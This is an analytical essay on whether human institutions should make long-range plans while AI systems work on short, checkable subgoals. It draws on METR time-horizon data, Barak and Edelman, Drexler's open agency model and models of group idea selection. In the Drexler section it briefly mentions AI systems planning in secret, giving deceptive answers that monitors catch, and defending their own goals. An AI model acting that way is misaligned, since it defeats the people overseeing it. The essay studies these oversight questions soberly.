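# Human institutions as planners for AI workers

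## People as planners, AI systems as workers

Anyone who uses capable AI systems must decide who makes the long-range plan. In one arrangement, people choose a distant goal, split it into bounded tasks, order them, and decide when to stop or change course, while AI systems carry out the tasks. Whoever makes these choices is the *planner*. An *AI worker* is an AI system that receives one bounded task, completes it and returns a result that someone can judge on its own. The task is a *subgoal* because it serves a larger plan that the worker does not choose. The planner may be a single person, a committee, a market or a whole field of science. Economists, psychologists and philosophers of science have long studied which of these makes better decisions.

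In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, an essay from the days of GPT-3, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman distinguish planners from workers by how soon others can assess their work. Engineers can assess a piece of software or a bridge design as soon as it is finished. Even though the bridge has to last for decades, they can test its strength before they build it. Nobody can assess a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that scientists have long-range plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and it was far from obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The reader is right about scientists, and many other jobs also combine planning with the work of carrying out a plan.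 In Hamilton's case, proving a single step is a worker's task, while deciding to risk years on the outline is a planner's.

The arrangement is attractive because it is safer. If developers train a system only on short tasks, and users give it nothing else, the system has less opportunity to form long-term goals of its own, and people can check each result before assigning the next task. The drawback is that the plan is only as good as the people who make it, and an AI worker that completes a pointless task well still produces a useless result.

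Barak and Edelman's case for the safety half rests on how developers train models. Developers adjust a model until it scores well on some objective. If that objective covers only a short stretch of output, training does not reward the model for accepting a loss now for a much later gain. They use the example of GPT-3, which learned to predict the next word of human text. A model that aimed for the best total score over a long passage could print "blah" repeatedly. The first few would score badly, but after ten or so the next "blah" would be almost certain, and the score would be nearly perfect from then on. GPT-3 does not do this. They conclude that training on a short objective will consistently produce a long-range goal only if that goal is causally related to the objective, or at least has a lasting correlation with it.

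Some systems could still develop a long-range goal by accident, as Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote, but they expect preventing this to be easier than aligning a system that developers built to care about the distant future. Training has also changed since they wrote. At the time, reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a reward for the outcome, had seen little success outside games. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits the same method with gains in coding and mathematics. A reward for a finished program covers a much longer series of actions than a reward for one word, so the protection depends on how short the tasks stay.

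### How long AI systems can work alone

A few years ago, the case for having people plan and AI systems carry out the work was obvious, because AI systems could only do short tasks. The best-known record of how this changed is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which is regularly updated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on a task, gives AI agents the same task, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours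 or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The problem is a shortage of hard tasks, because a measurement needs some that the model fails. METR (2026) more than doubled its number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer in January, but still had only 31. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR's staff in November, reports results on a wider set of tasks. According to Newsroom America, some of the new tasks are far longer and more open-ended, and some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. METR also rates newer models such as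 Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two assessments seem hard to reconcile, and both come from secondhand reports.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how many hours they take people. People often misread it as the time an AI system can run unattended, but METR says that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls that Anthropic made a separate claim about running time in late 2025, when it said Claude could work by itself for more than 30 hours while building a Slack-style chat application.

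METR also does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since many workers could divide them up. Its typical long task is hard to split, such as repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault. A planner can keep tasks short without losing anything when the work divides neatly, but on the repair job someone has to pass on what each worker learned to the next.

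The exact values are somewhat uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed them from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the effect of errors in the human times. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be as short as 7 hours or as long as 37.

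Agents do much worse on real work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can be scored by a program. In a workplace, as Lee points out, it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents at the company completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the rates were 23% and 13%. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates the length of task that agents complete with 80% success, instead of 50%, at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes a correction in the agents' favour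 for ambiguous assignments and broken tools. On METR's tasks, the equivalent figure for Claude Mythos Preview is 4 hours.

Keeping AI workers to short tasks is increasingly a choice, because the technical reason for it is fading, though faster in some places than in others. Where a program can check the result, a laboratory can already hand over a task that would take a person a day or two and expect it to succeed about half the time. That is good enough if failures are easy to spot, and a one-hour limit is then optional. Messy work still needs short tasks if the user wants reliability. But OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, so a planner who counts on that limit lasting is taking a risk.

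People also still do most of the planning at AI companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research and found that human researchers were in control and AI models worked largely as research assistants. METR also saw signs that the models could soon have a larger autonomous role. At OpenAI, agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that OpenAI's specialists credit people with most of the key ideas behind its recent models. One of them believed he was still a better judge than the models of which ideas deserve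 attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

### What a planner has to do

A laboratory might direct 300 AI workers in the search for a new antibiotic. (At OpenAI, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once by mid-October.) The workers read papers, propose molecules, predict which ones will be toxic and analyse technicians' test results. A chemist can check the output of each task. The laboratory could screen soil bacteria for unknown compounds, alter an old antibiotic that no longer works, design small proteins from scratch, or look for a drug that switches off the bacteria's resistance. A director or a five-member steering committee must decide which of these research lines to pursue, in what order, and when to drop one.

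That job consists of several separate acts:

1. Choosing the aim. A last-resort drug for hospitals and a cheap pill for common infections are different goals, and no experiment shows which is the better one.
2. Generating options. Somebody has to think of the resistance switch before anyone can weigh it against the rest.
3. Predicting results: how likely each line is to yield a usable drug, how soon, and at what cost.
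4. Choosing, which here means dividing 300 workers among the lines.
5. Sequencing. Early toxicity tests weed out hopeless molecules, but they use up effort on molecules that may not kill bacteria anyway.
6. Revising. After eight months without a hit, the planner has to decide whether the soil bacteria deserve a ninth.

A planner can be good at one of these and poor at another. For example, a reader commenting on an article by AI Impacts, a research group, pointed out that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars to get a well-traded asset market to design a nuclear power plant. Traders can price a design once it exists, which helps with prediction, but someone else has to produce the design.

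People can also give some of the acts to AI systems and keep the rest. Barak and Edelman contrast an "AI advisor", which simulates the effects of decisions and perhaps suggests a few, with an "AI CEO", which picks a whole strategy. The CEO's users must follow its strategy on trust because no short explanation of its merits exists. The advisor helps with the second and third acts but leaves the choice to people.

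### Institutions, and what to compare them with

The five-member committee is a small *institution*, a lasting arrangement of people and rules that turns many judgments into one decision or one allocation of effort. Four kinds matter here. Committees and crowds produce an answer by discussion, by vote, or by averaging separate opinions. In a forecasting pool, people put probabilities on stated events and an organiser combines them. In markets, prices draw money and effort towards some projects and away from others. In scientific communities, researchers have no common boss, pick their own problems and compete for credit. The antibiotic laboratory could imitate any of these, for instance by giving ten AI workers to each of thirty chemists and letting every chemist follow a hunch.

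AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists ways groups outdo individuals, but only some of them concern planning. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, and a hospital can treat more illnesses than any single doctor, but neither fact shows that ten people choose a better treatment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a related distinction between collective and quality superintelligence. Other advantages on the list do affect judgment. Group members catch one another's mistakes, and random errors tend to cancel when their estimates are averaged.

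Claims that groups are "better" don't specify what they are better than. Suppose the five committee members estimate that the soil bacteria will take 12, 19, 23, 29 and 32 months to yield a candidate drug, and the true figure turns out to be 20. The average of their estimates is 23, which is off by 3 months, while the individual estimates are off by 6.6 months on average. The committee is much more accurate than its average member but less accurate than the member who said 19, and it would also be less accurate than an AI planner that said 22.

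These are three different standards, and meeting the lowest is weak evidence of meeting the others. AI Impacts writes that a group's average is typically more accurate than the estimate of "any individual in the group". This could mean that the average is typically more accurate than a randomly picked member, which is a modest claim, or than the best member, which is a bold one.

The best-member standard is the relevant one when a laboratory chooses between a director and a committee, because the laboratory can appoint its best judge as director, provided it knows who that is. The chemist who said 19 looks best in hindsight but may have been lucky, so a fair test identifies the best member from past results and then compares that person with the group on new questions. If the committee does worse than an AI planner, the laboratory may still prefer human planners for safety, but it will know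 that it is accepting worse plans in exchange. This comparison has to be repeated with every new generation of models.

How well a group does on any of the three depends heavily on the kind of mistakes its members make. Suppose five friends guess how long the drive to a wedding will take. One always drives too fast and another allows for too many stops, but these quirks largely cancel in the average. None of them knows that the bridge on the route is closed, so all five guesses are too short, and so is the average. Pooling their judgments cannot remove this *shared error*, the part of people's mistakes that they have in common.

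The 3-month error left in the committee's average could be chance, since the committee has only five members, but it could also have a common source. If all five chemists trained on older, slower screening methods, that experience would push all their estimates upwards. Adding twenty chemists with the same training would make the average less variable but would not correct this bias.

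## The case that institutions plan better than any one person

The case for leaving long-range plans to human institutions, even when AI systems are far more intelligent than any person, rests on two claims: that extra intelligence does little for long-range planning, and that people who share knowledge and tools achieve far more than any of them could alone. Barak and Edelman defend both in a 2022 essay arguing that AI systems are unlikely to take over the world. Their main argument compares one human leader with one AI leader, so it favours institutions only if people also plan better together than alone. They address that point in their discussion of human history.

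### Why extra intelligence may add little

Barak and Edelman's first premise is that a better forecaster's advantage shrinks as forecasts reach further ahead. A large computer model predicts tomorrow's rain much better than a simple rule does, but the gap narrows with each further day until neither does better than the seasonal average. They expect the same of most big decisions, because the results depend on many people who are hard to predict. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on those in between. One reader thought that skill is of some use even in very distant forecasts, but agreed that extra intelligence helps most at middle distances. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since made a similar argument about forecasting events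 such as elections.

Pinball shows why the lead shrinks. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. If a player knows the position to within a hundredth of a millimetre, the error after five hits is about 3 centimetres. Measuring a hundred times more precisely delays that error by fewer than three hits. *You can’t predict a game of pinball* argues that this limits any player's skill, however intelligent they are.

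The next premise is that AI systems have their greatest advantage in work that people can judge in isolation. This partly follows from how developers train them. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a long series of actions, and each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. The system will complete 20 actions about 36% of the time but 100 actions only about 0.6% of the time, so on long tasks it rarely gets the reward it needs to learn from. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a company can't rerun a year to test a different decision.

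In 2022, a reader asked Barak whether he was predicting that AI systems in, say, 2026 would be unable to pursue goals on their own for long periods. He replied that such systems would advance in short steps that people can understand, as a self-driving car would get from New York to Los Angeles by driving from one point to the next. He did not expect developers to train the car by rewarding it only when it reached Los Angeles. Developers have since come somewhat closer to that kind of training by rewarding coding agents for finished programs, though people can still check those programs immediately.

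From these premises, Barak and Edelman conclude that people who plan with the help of short-task AI are at little disadvantage against an AI system that plans for itself. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisors, and the other made up entirely of AI systems. The two firms' engineers are equally good, so the all-AI firm can pull ahead only through better strategy, where extra intelligence helps least. Barak explained in a comment that he doubted an AI chief executive would dominate people the way chess programs do, but that he did not claim it would be worse than a human one.

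In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone, as Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote. The major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, presumably because the human players no longer contributed anything. A human chief executive could likewise have nothing to contribute if business turns out to be more like chess than like the weather.

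### Predicting and steering

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to the first premise on LessWrong, an online forum where the essay also appeared. A chaotic system loses all trace of its starting point only if it stays within bounds. A pinball cannot leave the board, so after enough hits it could be almost anywhere, wherever it started. Wealth and technology are far from their limits, and both have kept growing for a long time. Kosoy concluded that an AI system still has plenty of room to plan better than people.

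Barak answered that the future has a predictable part and a chaotic part. Growth is in the predictable part, but a fairly simple rule forecasts it about as well as anything can. The chaotic part is just noise in the long run, and noise disrupts complicated rules more than simple ones. Kosoy found this unconvincing without a more rigorous statement. She replied that slow and fast processes influence each other, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work backwards to what it should do now.

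Barak's answer is good on forecasting, but a planner also acts. A company may be able to use a trend line to predict how fast an economy will grow, but not to learn how to win a larger share of it. AI Impacts points out that even in pinball, an AI could beat people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. In the antibiotic laboratory, a good director finds experiments that fail early and cheaply, without being able to predict which soil sample contains a drug. That takes skill, and the argument about prediction doesn't show that the skill can't exceed the human level. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts the limits on prediction and still holds that a superintelligent system could outsmart humanity.

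A small advantage can also be enough to win. One reader gave the example of an army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy. So even if "little is lost", that loss may matter when firms or countries compete.

### What the scores of chief executives show

Barak and Edelman also argue from evidence about people that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, chief executives and politicians would have test scores in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. They take their figures from Dal Bó and colleagues, who used the Swedish army's entrance tests for men.

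| Occupation | Score above average (standard deviations) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

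The heads of the largest firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on intelligence tests. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that long-range decisions demand less of this kind of intelligence than medicine or law does. Companies might in principle do better with more intelligent leaders, but Barak and Edelman find it implausible that firms paying so much would all keep hiring the wrong people.

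Average scores can understate how much intelligence helps a chief executive. One reader objected that the job also takes charisma, luck and a feel for other people. If charisma and intelligence are independent, only one person in 10,000 is in both the top 0.1% for intelligence and the top 10% for charisma. Firms would then mostly appoint moderately intelligent people even if every extra point of intelligence made a chief executive better. The scores in the table also rise with the size of the firm. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, a study of the same Swedish data cited by another reader, found that scores increase steadily with a firm's assets and the chief executive's pay, though the effect is not very large.

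The data also include nobody much more intelligent than humans. Barak replied that he saw no evidence of a sudden jump in the value of intelligence far above the human range, though he could not rule one out. Edelman conceded that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. The table shows that people can reach top positions without exceptional scores, but it does not show that a planner with exceptional abilities would do no better.

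Edelman also replied that even if more intelligence would improve a chief executive's decisions, short-task AI systems might supply all of that improvement. A reader applied this idea to Amazon. Jeff Bezos could perhaps read 1,000 pages of reports a day, all of them summaries, while an AI chief executive could take in the records of every customer's clicks, which the reader estimated to be about 30 million times as much information. If AI systems read the records for him, Bezos either decides using a tiny part of what the firm knows, which would put the firm at a disadvantage, or approves what the systems have already worked out, which would mean that he no longer plans. But Amazon has never depended on one person's reading. As an institution, it draws on thousands of managers who each know their own part of the business in detail.

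### From one leader to many people

Barak and Edelman claim that individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck on human achievement since people developed language. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more of other people's work, not because he was more intelligent. By their rough figures, economic output has grown ten-thousandfold since the Scientific Revolution and the distances people can measure in space have grown a trillionfold, even though human brains are much the same as those of hunter-gatherers.

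One argument for institutions is that people are like the cells of a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell follows a simple rule that depends only on its neighbours. With a suitable rule and enough cells, the grid can carry out any computation, and its power then depends on the resources of the whole grid. If people are like this, how many of them an organisation connects, and how well, should matter more than how intelligent its director is. The economist Friedrich Hayek likewise argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among many people.

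One reader found a gap in the historical argument. Achievement depends on intelligence and on resources such as books, computers and colleagues. Over history, those resources have changed while intelligence has stayed about the same. History is therefore evidence that better tools and more shared knowledge raise output at a fixed level of intelligence, but it can't show what more intelligence would add.

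A second gap separates achieving things from planning them. The Scientific Revolution happened because many people followed their own ideas and later generations kept what worked. Nobody set it as a goal, split it into subgoals and assigned them. The antibiotic laboratory could copy this by pursuing many research lines at once, but humanity's accumulated knowledge does not by itself make the steering committee better at choosing between them, and an AI planner can read the same books as the committee.

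Barak and Edelman also write that a group of people with computers and the internet would outperform any individual at almost any intellectual task, including an IQ test. That is plausible for an IQ test, because a group can usually recognise the right answer once somebody finds it, but nobody can check a ten-year strategy that way. Their two claims are a good reason to doubt that one very intelligent planner would plan far better than everyone else, but a weaker reason to expect a committee to plan better than its best member.

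### Drexler's open agency

A different approach is to split the planning itself between people and AI systems. Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, contrasts this with a "unitary agent", a single AI system that forms a plan internally, possibly in secret, and carries it out. In the antibiotic laboratory, his alternative would work roughly like this:

1. People state the goal, for example a drug for resistant hospital infections, together with a budget and perhaps a rough outline. They give this to several AI models as a prompt.
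2. The models write many different plans, most of which nobody will use.
3. Independent AI critics compare the plans. A poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.
4. People choose a plan with the critics' help.
5. Separate AI agents carry it out in small steps, under schedules and budgets.
6. Independent monitors check the results and help people revise the plan.

Drexler thinks this approach suits projects that need several skills over a long time, such as building a factory or developing a drug, while a single agent is fine for driving a car. Very capable AI models could fill any of the roles he describes. A reader compared Drexler's approach with the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials have fixed responsibilities, specialist training and written records.

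People choose the aim. They share the work of choosing between plans and revising them with AI systems, which also generate the options, predict results and do most of the sequencing. This gives AI a larger part in planning than Barak and Edelman's "advisor" has. How large a part is unclear, because Drexler writes only that critics "help select" plans. One reader worried that human decisions would make the arrangement too slow to stop a dangerous AI system. Another replied that an AI model could judge whether a plan meets the users' preferences, so nobody would have to wait for a person. But this removes the delay by removing the human choice, which was the reason for having people plan.

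The reader who worried about speed also asked what the model adds to giving an organisation AI tools, as many firms already do. The same commenter replied that the system that writes a plan does not carry it out, so it cannot steer the work toward its own goals. Ten or twenty other AI models can also answer the same question, which makes a deceptive answer stand out, though this takes about ten or twenty times as much computing. Both features improve safety, but they do not make people any better at recognising a good plan.

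Another reader doubted that choosing between finished plans gives people much influence. Picking one plan out of 16 conveys 4 bits of information, as much as four yes-or-no answers, while a serious plan contains thousands of bytes. Even picking one out of four billion conveys only 32 bits. The reader suggested showing people two plans at a time and having the models write the next two based on the answer. Someone who reads 16 plans this way gives eight answers instead of the equivalent of four, and the advantage grows quickly with the number of plans. For a steering committee, this is a reason to comment on early drafts instead of voting on a final list.

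Drexler also expects goals to be easier to change in an open agency, because planning models take their goal from a prompt while a unitary agent may defend its own. A reader answered that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies also have many parts and can be very hard to redirect. A corporation of good people can still do harm. Another reader pointed out that every part of an agency has a reason to enlarge its budget. The commenter who had defended the model replied that people would stop using any AI system they caught deceiving them. That addresses dishonest parts, but the reader was worried that the whole could go wrong even if its parts were mostly honest. The laboratory's human side can also be hard to redirect. Changing the prompt takes a minute, but a committee whose members each run one of the research lines may need months to agree on a new one.

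## The case that groups add breadth but not better strategy

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that people combine their abilities well on some kinds of work and hardly at all on others. Its first example is a Boeing airliner, which is far better than anything one Boeing engineer could design alone, because the work splits into thousands of parts that people can design at the same time. Its second is a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go against the world champion in 2010. The company would have lost even with its strongest player choosing the moves. The other employees would have added little, because the value of each stone depends on all the others, so they could not have divided up the work of choosing a move.

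According to the article, corporate strategy "seems to behave more like Go than like airplane design". Companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive. If this is right, the antibiotic laboratory should appoint its best strategist as director and use everyone else as a source of information.

### Pooling beliefs and pooling strategies

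Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains why strategic skill might be hard to combine. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low. It is instrumentally efficient if you cannot think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it uses. Prices in heavily traded stock markets come close to the first standard, since nobody can reliably predict 10% changes in the shares of large American companies over a month. No known agent meets the second standard outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe.

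The difference comes from who can profit by correcting a mistake. A trader who knows that a share is overpriced can sell it, which pushes the price down, but a trader who knows that a company has a bad strategy can't change the strategy. Arbital notes that a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many traders had known for years was a mistake. Prediction markets are meant to pool beliefs about events that people can soon check, but no known method does the same for strategies. If companies were instrumentally efficient, a customer could get the best imaginable solution to any strategic problem just by writing a contract that paid for quality.

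That is a very high standard for a planner to meet. Among thousands of employees and outside observers, someone will nearly always have seen a better strategy, but the laboratory benefits only if it can identify that person beforehand. A reader commenting on the article raised a similar objection, that neither economic value nor safety changes much at the point where a system becomes smarter than people in every way. Likewise, a steering committee can plan better than the director it replaced even if its plans could still be much improved.

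Whether groups must lose efficiency is also disputed. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that a group of agents usually keeps only weak efficiency, meaning that no series of trades can leave it with less than it started with. Strong efficiency, meaning that the group takes every certain gain, is lost in this speaker's view as soon as agents combine. The other speaker objects that efficient systems do combine. A steering committee on which every member has a veto shows how the loss can happen. It never makes a change that every member thinks is worse, but it passes up any improvement that one member dislikes.

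### Breadth and height

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, illustrates the same limit with a graph of ability across all skills. Each specialist on a rocket project is very good at one thing, such as engines or aerodynamics, so each person's graph has a narrow peak. The team can use its best specialist for each skill, so its graph is much broader than any member's but no higher than the highest individual peak. Adding people with new skills lets the team do more kinds of work, but it doesn't let the team do any one thing better than its best member can.

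*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group guide, summarises a similar distinction from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

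AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles on AI safety, applies these categories to companies. Companies come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any current group. Companies can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. They lack the speed kind, because no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack the quality kind. The site suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded.

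The thought experiment about the physicists assumes that all of them are average, which rules out the simple remedy of hiring Einstein. A real institute could hire him, but it would then have to recognise that he was right, which is a different problem from producing the idea.

Breadth can also improve a strategy. A plan to alter an old antibiotic may fail because the molecule is toxic, because bacteria already resist it, or because nobody can manufacture it cheaply. A committee with an expert on each of these will reject some plans that a brilliant chemist would have approved. Strategic skill is also harder to define in planning than in Go, where the better player usually wins. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, disputes the assumption that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. A director may be the best judge of which line of research will work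 but a poor judge of when to drop it, in which case the committee has no single best strategist to outperform.

### How much the best of many ideas is worth

A group can also ask each member for a plan and keep the best one. Miles built a simple model of this, in which each person proposes one idea. The quality of each idea is a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so most ideas score between 80 and 120, and about one in 40 scores above 140.

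On average, the idea it keeps has a quality of

100 + 20 × m(n)

where n is the number of people and m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two people m(n) is 0.56, so the best idea averages 111. For 100 people m(n) is 2.51, which gives 150, and for 1,000 people it is 3.24, which gives 165. The next 900 people add 15 points, while the first 100 added 50. Miles left the figure for seven billion people to his viewers, and it comes to about 228.

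In the talk he gives lower figures of about 107 for two people, 125 for 100 and 135 for 1,000. These are close to what the model would give with a standard deviation of 10 or 11 instead of 20. His conclusion that returns diminish holds either way, but his stated model gives a group of 100 twice the advantage he says it does.

Miles adds two reasons why even this is too optimistic. People's ideas resemble one another, and a group may not recognise its best idea. Both fit into one formula:

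100 + 20 × r × √(1 − ρ) × m(n)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the quality of different people's ideas. It acts like shared error in estimates, because choosing among the proposals can't remove a weakness they all have. Only the remaining share of the variance, 1 − ρ, comes from differences between the ideas, so the standard deviation the group can exploit is 20 × √(1 − ρ).

The other new term, r, measures how well the chooser's ranking matches the real differences in quality. It is 1 if the chooser always ranks the ideas correctly and 0 if the ranking is no better than random. When r is 0.5, the idea that looks best has, on average, half the lead over the average idea that the truly best one has. If the ideas are also independent (ρ = 0), 100 people produce a plan worth 100 + 20 × 0.5 × 2.51, or about 125.

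| People | Perfect choice, independent ideas | r = 0.5, independent ideas | r = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 106 | 104 |
| 10 | 131 | 115 | 111 |
| 100 | 150 | 125 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 132 | 123 |

These corrections determine whether the group beats its best member. Suppose the laboratory has one chemist whose ideas average 130 and 100 others whose ideas average 100. With a perfect chooser, the plan selected from the 100 others would score 150 on average. With an r of 0.5 it would score only 125, so the laboratory would do better to use the first plan the best chemist thinks of.

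The formula also shows that a laboratory with many AI workers should spend its effort on raising r rather than n. AI workers can easily write 1,000 plans, but going from 100 plans to 1,000 helps no more than raising r from 0.5 to 0.65, and AI systems trained in similar ways may well produce plans with a high ρ. If people keep the final choice, they contribute mostly through r.

### Move 37

Miles illustrates the limits of a chooser with a move by AlphaGo, a Go program built by the AI company DeepMind, in its 2016 match against world champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in one game surprised the commentators, and one thought it was a mistake, but it more or less won the game. Miles argues that a company playing Go would never make that move. Even if an employee happened to suggest it, the people in charge would reject it because good players knew not to play there.

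In the formula, r is the same for every idea. Move 37 suggests that r falls as ideas become too good for the chooser to understand, and among the very best ideas, the chooser may even rank better ones lower. Asking more people would then stop helping, because the group would reject the best of the extra ideas. The laboratory's committee could face the same problem with a plan from an AI system that is a better strategist than any committee member.

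However, a committee with 300 workers can try ten plans for a month before choosing, rather than judge every plan on paper. If the trials raise r from 0.5 to 0.8, the value of the plan it picks from 100 rises from 125 to 140. A month may be long enough to reveal a bad plan for killing bacteria, but it often won't reveal a bad choice of which market to enter.

AlphaGo also complicates the argument from Go, because a company built it even though no group of people could have combined their skill to play as well. Bostrom allows for this by distinguishing what each kind of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first creating one of the other kinds. Groups of engineers are good at building programs because the work can be divided among them. A company that is no better at strategy than its best individual members may be able to build a system that is, but the system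 would then be the planner.

### Ideas that build on one another

Miles's model allows the group a single round, so nobody sees anyone else's idea, improves it or combines it with another. A reader of AISafety.info distinguished many minds working side by side from minds whose work is organised, and saw no reason why a sufficiently clever organisation of ordinary people couldn't think at a higher level than any of them. The idea now also appears in discussions of AI agents. An essay in *Science* predicts that such agents will form a collective superintelligence, because humanity already solves problems beyond any individual. Holme (2026) responds sceptically in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*.

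A small change to the model shows how much organisation could matter. Ten people each propose a plan, and the group keeps the best, which averages 131. In each of nine further rounds, everyone suggests one change to that plan, and the group adopts the best of the ten. The effects of the suggested changes average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so each round adds 7.7 points and the plan ends at 200. If a hundred people each propose one plan and the group keeps the best, it reaches only 150. With an r of 0.5, the ten people reach 150 and the hundred reach 125.

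The assumption that good changes never run out is generous. One person who made all 100 suggestions would also reach 200, only more slowly, unless one person's suggestions are more alike than ten people's. *Superintelligence 5* makes much the same point about collective intelligence in general, arguing that a fast enough single system could do anything a group can, and could try varied approaches one after another. Human planners are not fast, so they still benefit from the variety a group offers and the time it saves.

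The laboratory studies of groups that AI Impacts surveyed give some support to both sides. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved far more puzzles than individuals. On two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them, which is evidence that other people raise r. Taylor and Faust's 1952 study used a version of twenty questions, in which each question should depend on the answers so far. Groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. In Thorndike's 1938 study, groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. Making a crossword resembles strategy in that every word limits the others. All of these tasks were small, so they provide little evidence about plans that take years.

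Science is a much larger test, but its results are harder to interpret. A participant in the reading group counted significant advances using four lists and reported that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. If the number of scientists grew by about as much, which is a rough guess, the total number of advances hardly changed. That would be even worse than the slow growth in Miles's model. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments were simple and earned a Nobel Prize, while a publishable result a few years later required stacking several flawless layers in exact positions. The same participant doubted that science would keep its pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. The count fits both explanations, so it doesn't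 establish that extra scientists add nothing.

### Is strategy really like Go?

The parts of an airliner also depend on one another. A heavier engine needs a stronger wing, which adds more weight. Engineers can still divide the work because they can specify what each part must do and test it before the aircraft flies. The Lifeboat Foundation, paraphrasing Bostrom, says that groups solve problems by breaking them into parts that people can pursue in parallel and verify independently. Being able to verify the parts may matter more than being able to work on them in parallel, since a ten-year strategy is easy to split into chapters but, as Barak and Edelman point out, hard to check in advance.

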